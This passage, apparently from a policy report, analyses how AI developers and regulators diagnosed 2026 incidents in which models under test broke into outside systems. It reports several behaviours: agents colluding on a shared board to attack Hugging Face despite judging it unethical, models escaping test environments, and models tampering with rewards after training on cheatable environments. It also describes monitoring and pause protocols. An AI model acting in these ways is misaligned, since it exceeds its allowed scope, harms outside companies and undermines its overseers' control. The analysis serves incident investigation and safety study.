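None of this measures how well anyone can tell a bad disposition in the model from a bad harness or network. The benchmarks mostly contain wrong answers and unfinished tasks. Their agents also often run on the same underlying model, so tracing a failure to the agent that searches the web doesn't show whether its instructions or its training were at fault. Tests with planted faults come closer to measuring this, but *VERSE* plants them in the harness and mostly one at a time. When *VERSE* planted two faults together, which is closer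 to what happened in the 2026 incidents, more runs failed than with either fault alone. It is unknown how often an automated method would find both causes.

### How experiments can mislead

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. They may be more careful because they expect to be watched, or less careful because they think nobody can get hurt, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulated exercises. This complicates layer swapping, because sealing a network also removes live web pages and other signs of the real world. Sealing could therefore change what the model believes as well as what it can reach, and investigators would then mistake part of the model's disposition for an effect of the environment.

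Testing a fix for a rare failure takes very many runs. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If that rate were the same across all tests, which it surely isn't, a developer would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in after a fix, because only then would the chance of such a result at the old rate fall to 5%. Investigators can save effort by starting each run just before the harmful decision. They then learn what the model does in that position, but not how often it gets there.

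Missing records limit any method of tracing a failure. When Chen and colleagues withheld the inputs that each component had received, accuracy in identifying the exact step responsible fell from 30% to 19%. They estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. Companies that keep only a model's replies, or that split the records between a developer and an outside tester, could face the same problem.

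Even a record that looks complete may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. When they restored these states, 9 of the 24 runs diverged from the original at a tool failure rate of 5%, and 20 did at a rate of 20%. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so engineers who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the discrepancy.

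Anthropic found that a model's stated reasoning is another imperfect record, and the same applies when a model diagnoses someone else's failure. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, while it read the shorter Who&When transcripts. The classifier identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, but the model itself identified it at most 14.3% of the time when asked. The model's activity contained information about the failure that its answers left out, so an automated investigator may be wrong even when the evidence is sufficient to find the cause.

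## Do incentives, law and haste explain the pattern better than team structure?

Experiments can show which layers contributed to a failure, but not why a company blamed one layer first. The reasons may have nothing to do with how the company divides work between teams. A diagnosis can affect sales and lawsuits, investigators can read some evidence much faster than the rest, and a contract may determine who sees the logs. If these factors explain the known cases, team structure may not be needed to explain them.

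### What a company gains from a diagnosis

A company has an incentive to blame a misconfigured network rather than the model's disposition. Engineers can close a connection in an afternoon, and the company can then truthfully say that the same attack won't happen again. A bad disposition may take months to train away and may return in the next model. It is also a defect in the product, and customers who read that the model they use is reckless may look for another. They would learn nothing bad about the model from reading that a test machine was online.

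Anthropic also had to consider investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched the offering.

On this view, companies should blame configuration whenever they plausibly can, as Anthropic did in July 2026. But legal risk may give them a reason to blame the model instead. In a negligence case, the question would be whether the company took reasonable care, and leaving a hacking test connected to the internet looks more careless than failing to predict what a new model would do. A company known for safety research may even gain credit for finding misalignment in its own model.

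Some incentive can explain almost any diagnosis, so explanations based on incentives are hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which incentive should have the most influence. No public evidence shows that lawyers or investors shaped the wording of these accounts.

### Quick evidence and outside vendors

Haste is a simpler explanation than team structure. A network log can show within minutes that a connection was open, but testing what Mythos 5 really believed took Anthropic weeks of re-runs. Any team with only a few days would probably have been confident about the connection and relied on the model's written reasoning to judge what it believed.

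The evidence a company can find fastest sometimes points to training rather than configuration. When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI knew which training changes it had just released and blamed them within days. So if haste explains the pattern, companies should first name whichever cause left the clearest record.

Contracts with vendors could produce the same pattern. A contract can divide responsibility more sharply than an org chart does, by specifying who configures the network, who keeps the records and who pays for damage. It also gives staff someone outside the company to blame. The developers that first blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular had different internal structures but the same vendor.

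The network was open, though, so the developers may have agreed on that simply because it was true. The contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't check what each side promised.

### What the law counts as an incident

Reporting laws can influence how developers diagnose a failure by making the duty to report depend on the diagnosis. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

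The Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, but Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them "without undue delay" (European Union, 2024). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls this a contradiction over whether a system or a model is involved. The duty falls on the company that makes the model, but the definition also covers the surrounding software, which another company may have built.

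The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) supplies the details. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, but not Meta. The table compares the code with two US state laws.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
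| What companies must report | Serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
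| Root-cause analysis | Required by the final report | Not required | Not required |
| Status in December 2026 | EU enforcement of the underlying duty began on August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Under the code, a company must report a serious breach if the model was involved, whether it blames the model or the network. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response, but needs no root-cause analysis. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it doesn't yet know something, it can record that.

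This timetable weakens the excuse that legal deadlines forced hasty attributions. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24, so a five-day limit would have expired on July 29, the day before its public post. Even if the code applied to those cases, it did not require Anthropic to say by then whether the failure was mainly in the model. The September assessment came 47 days after July 24, which would have met the deadline for a final report.

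The code may still influence what investigators find. It calls for a description of the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and failed safeguards. An investigator can list an open network as a failed safeguard, but the wording makes the model's behavior the natural place to start.

In its draft guidance on the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) proposed a but-for test that includes indirect causes. The draft *Reporting Template* (2025) has a space for preliminary conclusions in early reports and leaves root causes to the final report. A company can apply a but-for test without ranking the causes, so the test suits the decision to report.

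In California, a developer's diagnosis of an incident can determine whether there is anything to report. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one after unauthorized access to a model's weights and the other after loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. None of these three fits the break-ins of 2026.

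The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to elicit that behavior. A company that concludes its agents merely used an open connection probably has nothing to report under this heading, but one that concludes they hid their activities from its staff might. SB 53 therefore gives companies a modest reason to prefer a diagnosis of operational failure over one of deception. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

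Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. It found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, partly because the threat of fines can deter reporting. For general-purpose models, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should help, but a company might still hesitate to describe a suspected flaw in its model to an agency that can fine it.

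Wei and Heim also distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders, and describe them as traditionally separate fields. The incident involved both, because OpenAI's agents attacked from inside the company's own network. If OpenAI's responders missed the connection because they had trained in only one of these fields, merging the teams would not have fixed the problem immediately.

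### The regulators' inquiries

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible violations of consumer protection law. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the agency's formal demands. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a minor site's summary of that article, says that the agency sent them on October 14 and that each runs to more than 50 pages. They cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

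The European Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests about the break-ins. The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

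Both companies may have a defense, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and being tested. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the exemption covers such testing. But Stanciuc's article on the planned investigations cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

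The text of the Act can support either side. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test its models on real targets, so it is unclear whether an accident counts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the breach to the AI Office.

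If the Commission pursues the risk-assessment argument, an operational diagnosis could become the more dangerous one for the company. The public may forgive a company for thinking that fictional targets posed little risk, but a regulator could treat that belief as evidence of a poor risk assessment.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to tell apart if one asks what would change the diagnosis.

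| Main influence | The diagnosis should change when | It should stay much the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Team structure | Another team examines the same evidence under the same incentives | The same team writes for a different audience |
| Incentives | The audience or the penalties change, so private and public accounts should differ | Another team takes over under the same pressures |
| Haste | Investigators get more time and evidence, so later reports should converge | Another team has equally little time |
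| Vendor contracts | The developer runs the test itself | The developer reorganizes its own teams |

Anthropic's revision can't show which explanation is right, because the legal situation changed along with the time investigators had, their methods and their assignment. The EU's enforcement powers took effect three days after the July post, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests a week before Anthropic's August 31 account. The Next Web quotes a lawyer, Elisabetta Righini, as saying that a misleading answer to the office is "finable on its own". The threat of a fine might have made Anthropic more candid, but nothing public suggests that it did, and haste explains the change at least as well.

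Later accounts have partly converged, which also supports haste as the explanation. However, the researchers who agreed about Mythos 5, at Anthropic and the British institute, share a specialty, which may be why they agreed. Irregular did not agree, but it published its account before Anthropic's September assessment. If it came to the same view after reading the new evidence, that would support haste, but if it still disagreed, that would suggest that its business or its place in the supply chain mattered more.

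A little evidence suggests that companies' private and public accounts differ. Anthropic kept giving the press one explanation for Claude Code's decline after it had found another cause, and OpenAI's employees described more specific doubts about GPT-4o than the company did. In both cases the public account made the company look somewhat better, but the difference could be innocent, for example if a press office reused an old answer.

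Incentives explain OpenAI's missed warnings less well. When on-call staff let the hacking test continue on June 27, the public didn't know about it and OpenAI had no official account to protect. Concern about publicity or lawsuits could have shaped what OpenAI wrote in August, but it could hardly have affected its responders' understanding in June. Public relations can therefore explain only the last stage of a diagnosis, when a company decides what to publish.

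The GPT-4o case also counts against the simplest version of the incentive explanation, since OpenAI blamed its own training and launch decision. xAI's account of Grok fits that version better because xAI cleared the underlying model, but haste could also explain this, since prompts were the first thing its engineers could test. A later investigation of the model might show whether speed or self-interest mattered more, but xAI doesn't appear to have published one.

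Regulators may eventually supply better evidence. Signatories of the EU code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, and the FTC's demands could cover internal documents that show what investigators thought before anyone edited the public version. If the internal diagnosis was harsher than the public one and the company knew it at the time, incentives would become the leading explanation. But outsiders may never see these records, because the code's publication duty covers summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, not incident reports.

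### Can structure and incentives be separated?

Structure and incentives are arguably not competing explanations. A company gives budgets, targets and promotions to particular teams, so its structure partly consists of incentives. OpenAI's product team, for instance, tracked how often people came back to ChatGPT. If the team favored launching the flattering GPT-4o, it would be hard to say whether its target or its position in the company was the reason, since it had that target because of its position.

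The objection is right about incentives within a company, because moving an alignment researcher into a product group changes the researcher's manager, colleagues and goals together. An experiment could hold incentives constant by giving two teams the same case file and the same reward for accuracy. Any difference between their diagnoses would then have to come from training or habit. But the result might not apply to daily work, where the teams' rewards differ.

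Pressures on the whole company are easier to distinguish from the effects of team structure. A stock offering or a possible fine should push every team's diagnosis in roughly the same direction, whereas separate budgets and targets should make teams disagree. If security and alignment staff both privately suspected the model and the company publicly blamed the network, company-wide incentives would be the likelier cause. If each privately blamed the other's layer, their division into teams would be a better explanation, whether because they knew different things or had different financial incentives. Public reports can't show which happened, because they give one agreed account and leave out any earlier disagreements.

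## Which internal arrangements make investigations more accurate?

A company can do little about the pressures that affect it as a whole, but it can decide who investigates a failure, by what method and with what authority. Most of these arrangements come from industries that investigated accidents long before AI developers existed. The table relates each arrangement to the five points where the division of labor can affect a diagnosis.

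| Arrangement | Point it mainly affects | What researchers or the company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation team from several departments | What evidence investigators can get, and when they stop | Depth and creativity of the reports |
| Separate technical authority | Which signals count as abnormal | Mostly whether the organization set it up |
| CAST, a method that looks for many causes | When investigators stop | How its results differ from those of other methods |
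| Blameless postmortem | Who speaks up, and what they reveal | Number of reports |
| OpenAI's misalignment protocol | Which teams receive an alert | No published results |
| Anthropic's review of training environments | Which warnings lead to a fix | Share of environments with problems |

Only the research on mixed teams comes close to measuring the quality of a diagnosis. The rest of the evidence concerns how many problems people report, how fast they respond, or whether they follow the procedure.

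### Investigation teams from several departments

The cause of a water leak in a new car can lie in any of several departments, so people who know only one department may not find it. *The Road to "Root Cause"* (MacDuffie, 1997) compared how three assembly plants looked for the causes of water leaks, paint defects and electrical defects. The plants solved problems better when they had detailed data that reflected several points of view, a common language for discussing defects, and "fuzzy" categories.

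The finding about categories is surprising because engineers usually want precise ones, but a precise category can lead people to decide too early who owns a problem. If an inspector has to record a leak as a sealing defect, the sealing department will probably receive it and may check only the seals. The "security incident" label may have had a similar effect on OpenAI's responders in July 2026. However, MacDuffie's evidence comes from case studies of three plants, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their categories.

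Research on nuclear power plants gives more direct evidence about teams. Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph (2002), in *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, studied 27 teams at three plants. Each team reported to managers on what had caused a problem and how to correct it. The researchers surveyed the team members and the managers, and rated the analysis and recommendations in each report. Teams with more varied work experience, more training, or more experience of investigating wrote better reports. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Organizational Learning in Nuclear Power Plants*, which describes the same research, adds that teams from a wider range of departments produced deeper and more creative analyses.

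A deep analysis can still be wrong, and the researchers had no independent record of the true causes to check the reports against. The result is encouraging, but it's a correlation among 27 teams, and plants may have assigned the most varied teams to problems that crossed several departments, which would have given those teams more to find.

Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, explains that individuals investigate most problems at plants, while multidisciplinary teams investigate the few that seem to go beyond any one department's knowledge. These teams have wider expertise than an individual, get information from colleagues more easily, and have more credibility with the people who must support their recommendations.

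A fire at a chemical plant shows how investigating across departments can help explain a failure. The fire started in a charge heater, a furnace that heats material before processing. Maintenance staff had changed how they removed coke, a carbon deposit, from the heater's tubes, and never checked that the new method worked. Operators had raised the burner pressure to increase production, and had changed which tubes they heated most without knowing the consequences. Investigators found that the new cleaning method had left coke in the tubes and that the hottest areas were now away from the instruments that should have detected danger, a combination that caused the fire.

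Carroll notes that the investigators could have stopped at a simple fix that would have prevented the same fire from recurring. But they also recommended that the plant look for side effects whenever it changed a production process, and the plant then introduced a procedure for doing so. An AI developer could use a similar procedure to catch mismatches like the one in the Opus 4.7 case, where opening a network connection made a sentence in the prompt false.

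The nuclear teams often had trouble getting managers to act on their findings. The teams wanted to find causes, while managers wanted practical recommendations that would restore control. Carroll described the same preference for quick fixes in a 1998 article on self-analysis in hazardous industries. Managers often stayed off the teams to save time and waited for a draft report. They then sometimes weakened the recommendations, merged them with other work or refused them because of the cost. Teams that included a manager or supervisor found it easier to reach a shared understanding with the managers who received their reports. Including one might also make colleagues less willing to criticize management, though the researchers don't report testing this.

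The company that had the heater fire instead had its teams present facts and careful causal reasoning without recommendations, so managers had to understand the problem and commission solutions themselves. Many of the Swedish accident investigators in Lundberg's interviews admitted favoring causes they knew how to remove, and investigators who don't have to propose a fix should have less reason to do this. But managers can more easily ignore an awkward finding if it doesn't come with a specific demand. Carroll doesn't compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

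### Weak fixes in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have used mixed teams to investigate serious errors. The main US accreditor has expected hospitals to carry out root-cause analyses since the late 1990s. The results suggest that assembling the right people isn't enough to make investigations accurate.

Patient-safety specialists rank fixes by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. A connector that can't attach to the wrong tube is a strong fix, a checklist is an intermediate one, and retraining staff or rewriting a policy is a weak one. In a 2018 study of 227 investigations at public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, Peter Hibbert and colleagues classified 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong and 48% as weak. 72% of the investigations led to no strong recommendations.

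Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they reviewed 302 investigations from eight years at one American academic medical center. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, followed by process changes and reinforcement of existing policies. Several types of event kept happening after the hospital had investigated them.

A weak fix doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. An investigation team may know that two drugs look too alike on the shelf but have no power over how the manufacturer packages them, so it recommends a reminder to read the label. Its report could still be accurate about the causes. But teams that expect to be able to recommend only training may stop looking once they find something that training could address. Neither study can show how often this happened, because the researchers rated the recommendations and did not reinvestigate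 the events.

The same ranking is useful for AI systems. An instruction in a prompt resembles a policy reminder, while a sealed network is more like the connector that can't attach to the wrong tube. But the ranking measures only how reliable a fix is, and sealing the network wouldn't change a model's tendency to act recklessly.

### NASA's technical authority

A team that reaches the right diagnosis may still lack the power to stop a project. In 2003 NASA's investigators proposed giving that power to people who had no responsibility for the schedule.

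The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank at launch and damaged the wing. Tanks had shed foam on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see this mainly as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came loose in October 2002, they did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have led to a more formal review.

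The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. Its other proposed duties included running the hazard-reporting systems, verifying that each shuttle was ready for launch, and deciding "what is and is not an anomalous event" (Spaceflight Now). NASA headquarters would fund it directly. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal).

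The power to define an anomaly matters because people don't investigate what they regard as normal. NASA had received similar advice after the Challenger accident in 1986, when a commission criticized its "silent safety" system, which lacked resources, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that NASA had fixed this, but instead described "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program".

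NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority and an Engineering and Safety Center. According to NASA (2004), the center drew on specialists from around the country to carry out independent tests, analysis and reviews. A task group that monitored the changes felt that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. The group was assessing compliance, and it was too early to measure results. NASA later revised the design to place much of the authority with engineering organizations at its field centers.

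After the changes, technical dissent could reach the person deciding whether to launch, but that person could still overrule it. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because of remaining doubts about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. The shuttle flew safely in July, but that doesn't show who was right, because a risk worth worrying about can still be small on any one flight. In the Challenger case, by contrast, senior officials said they had not known of the constraint on the booster seals.

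The later safety record is also weak evidence that the new arrangement was safer. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without a fatal accident, but it had flown 87 times without one between Challenger and Columbia, under the organization that the board condemned. Twenty-two flights are too few to show an improvement. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, and these changes could account for any improvement.

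Independence can weaken again over time. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the agency's Standing Review Boards, which also assess its projects independently but are separate from the technical authority. NASA had decentralized the process for running the boards. The auditors concluded that this left a gap in agency-level oversight and potentially a conflict of interest involving the directorates responsible for the missions.

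For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a group outside research that decides which model behavior is abnormal and who may continue a test despite it. On June 27, 2026, such a group at OpenAI might have ruled that it was not normal for agents to pass notes through a company server during a hacking exam. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide this themselves. But an outside group would know less about the models than the people who train them, and if it relied on those people for information, it could repeat their mistakes. That July, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction and merged safety with research.

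### CAST

Giving the decision to another group doesn't ensure that its investigators will look for more than one cause. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the board complains that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that makes this harder.

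Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system should have people, machines and rules that keep it within safe limits, and an accident means that together they failed. The investigator therefore asks why each control was inadequate rather than looking for the first thing that broke. The table illustrates the five steps with the Opus 4.7 case, using only what Anthropic and Irregular have published.

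| Step | Application to the Opus 4.7 case |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint, then list the events and the questions they raise | The loss was an intrusion into a real company's database. The hazard was that a model under test could act on outside systems, and the constraint was that the test must prevent this. One question is why the prompt denied an internet connection that existed. |
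| 2. Map who and what should have enforced the constraint | Anthropic supplied the prompt and commissioned the test. Irregular configured the machine. The prompt and the machine were supposed to limit the model, and no live monitor could stop it. |
| 3. For each part, ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed right at the time | The companies misunderstood each other about internet access. The model assumed that it had permission. Nobody has published who was supposed to check the connection. |
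| 4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole | Nobody is known to have compared the prompt with the network. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation, and a test range of fictional targets had seemed low-risk to everyone. |
| 5. Recommend changes, assign them and check later that they work | Verify that the environment is sealed before each run, write limits into the prompt as instructions and monitor the run live. Somebody then has to check that partners do this. |

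In step 3, "misconfiguration" is not a satisfying answer, because the investigator still has to explain why a competent engineer left the connection open. Leveson calls a controller's picture of what it controls a "process model", and the idea applies to software as well as people. Irregular's staff, Anthropic's staff and Claude each seem to have had a mistaken picture of the same test. In step 4, the investigator looks for faults between the parts, which a separate review of each part could miss.

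CAST still needs a stopping rule, because someone has to decide how far the control structure extends. An investigator who limited it to what Anthropic called "internal security posture" would leave out the company's supervision of Irregular. CAST is also better at finding contributing factors than at measuring how much each one mattered. To measure that, a developer would still need experiments that change one layer at a time.

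The evidence that CAST improves diagnosis is limited. In 2014 Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson applied STAMP, the theory behind CAST, and two other methods to a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They found that all three could take the whole system into account. STAMP followed systems theory most clearly, while the other two produced more concise findings. Comparisons like this use already investigated accidents, so they can't show whether CAST would have led the original investigators to different evidence. CAST also takes time, training and access to senior people, and investigators may lack all of these in the week before a disclosure.

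### Blameless postmortems

Step 3 of CAST works only if people are willing to explain what they did. Software companies try to encourage this with blameless postmortems, which John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy helped popularize in 2012. Allspaw argued that engineers who expect punishment will leave out details that others need to understand a failure. Investigators therefore assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why their actions made sense at the time. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, recommends a similar approach.

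There is good evidence that protection from punishment can increase reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and, in most cases, without penalty. The country's air traffic service received about 980 reports in the following year, up from about 15 the year before. This affects the first of the five points, since investigators can't diagnose a problem that nobody reports. But the increase doesn't show that they identified causes more accurately. Reporting has also grown at nuclear plants. According to Carroll, a typical plant formally identifies more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored ten years earlier.

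Critics object that blameless postmortems can hide decisions by management. Investigators can describe an engineer's mistake without naming the engineer, but a company has only one chief executive, and often only one person who could have approved a launch. If investigators leave out anything that might identify someone, the report will omit decisions about staffing and deadlines and include only technical faults that no one seems to have caused. A manager who commissions the postmortem has an interest in leaving those decisions out.

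The objection applies more to how companies use blameless postmortems than to the method itself. A company can record what someone decided and why without punishing them. Anthropic did this when it admitted that dropping some of Mythos 5's training tasks had been a mistake, without naming whoever made the choice. OpenAI's account of June 27 is less complete because it leaves out the instructions given to the on-call staff. In a good blameless postmortem, investigators would ask about those instructions, and the answer would probably lead to someone more senior.

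### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI announced an escalation protocol for misalignment that would become part of its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Severity levels will determine which behavior staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, arrange for affected parties to be notified, and approve a restart.

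The planned triggers would clearly cover OpenAI's message-board problem, whether the first sign was a model's behavior or a security alert. Covering both could help people with different specialties see the same evidence. The rule about restarts could also matter, because whoever has to approve a restart would have a natural opportunity to ask what the agents had been doing.

Under a related monitoring plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor of its models' reasoning flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

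Under the new rule, a severe alert should stop a test unless the teams can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on June 27 the test would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. The change should mainly speed up containment. Half an hour is enough to establish that a monitor misread a harmless command, but hardly enough to find out why a model looked for a way to escape.

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision on June 27. If the responders considered the agents' scan a normal part of a hacking test, they could have called the alert a false positive and let the test run. The alert also came from a cybersecurity tool separate from the reasoning monitors the rule applies to, although the planned severity levels would cover both. The rule's effect will depend largely on how OpenAI defines a false positive, and a deadline may encourage tired staff to use the term loosely.

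OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from the protocol. Useful results would include how often teams paused a run, how many alerts they dismissed and how many of those dismissals later proved wrong. A shorter response time alone would not show that the teams were diagnosing problems more accurately.

### Anthropic's review of training environments

Anthropic has more experience with dismissed warnings. By spring 2026, it had fallen behind in checking its training environments and had accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It required environments and rewards to meet a common specification, rebuilt its review process, and asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. Repaired environments had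 to be certified again before Anthropic could use them in another training run.

During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, including tasks that models could cheat on, broken tasks, and misconfigurations. This is evidence of better detection, since the earlier process had let those environments through. It doesn't show how many flaws the review missed, or that the flaws it found caused any particular failure.

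An experiment suggests that flaws of this kind can cause serious misbehavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' infrastructure and tampered with its own rewards. Both the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. But ordinary training includes a smaller share of such environments, and the experiment can't show how much harm that share does. Anthropic suspects that its spring review prevented worse incidents, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparison of models trained before and after the review.

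Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings, a problem that better detection could not fix, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects more collaboration with the environments' builders to make the monitors more precise. Working with builders could bring in knowledge the reviewers lack, but it could also give builders more influence over judgments about their own work, which the Columbia board wanted to prevent.

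In its August account, Anthropic doesn't say how many warnings reviewers wrongly dismissed, or whether any of those reviewers had built the environments involved. Its records could provide an unusually direct test of whether structure biases diagnosis, because the company later learned the warnings were right. If builders dismissed correct warnings about their own environments more often than other reviewers dismissed equally difficult ones, that would be good evidence of bias. If the rates were the same, overwork or vague criteria would better explain the mistakes.

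## Do outside investigators find causes that insiders miss?

Even a well-designed internal team works for the company whose failure it is investigating. Outsiders have less reason to protect anyone, but they know less about the system and often see only what the company shows them. Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems itself. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

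### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August 2026. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for their experiments.

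They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. On their third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a joint project, as they had thought. That agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

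In late July, people generally thought the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the hacking exam, an explanation that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a general way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, and were mostly trying to learn how the exam's grader worked. A company that accepted the theft explanation might have guarded its answer files more closely, which would have made little difference to agents that could already produce the answers.

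OpenAI's companion post gives the same motive as the outside investigators. This isn't quite independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew partly on their work for its report. Nothing public shows who identified the motive first.

The accounts differ more in how they describe cooperation. OpenAI reported that some agents called the activity unethical and refused to join. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. These agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and other agents pressed them to do so.

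OpenAI traces the agents' habits to training that rewarded cheating and persistence. That may well be right, but it doesn't obviously explain why an agent would sacrifice its own score for the group. The outside investigators couldn't pursue this question very far because their assignment didn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. Their assignment excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own servers in early July, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

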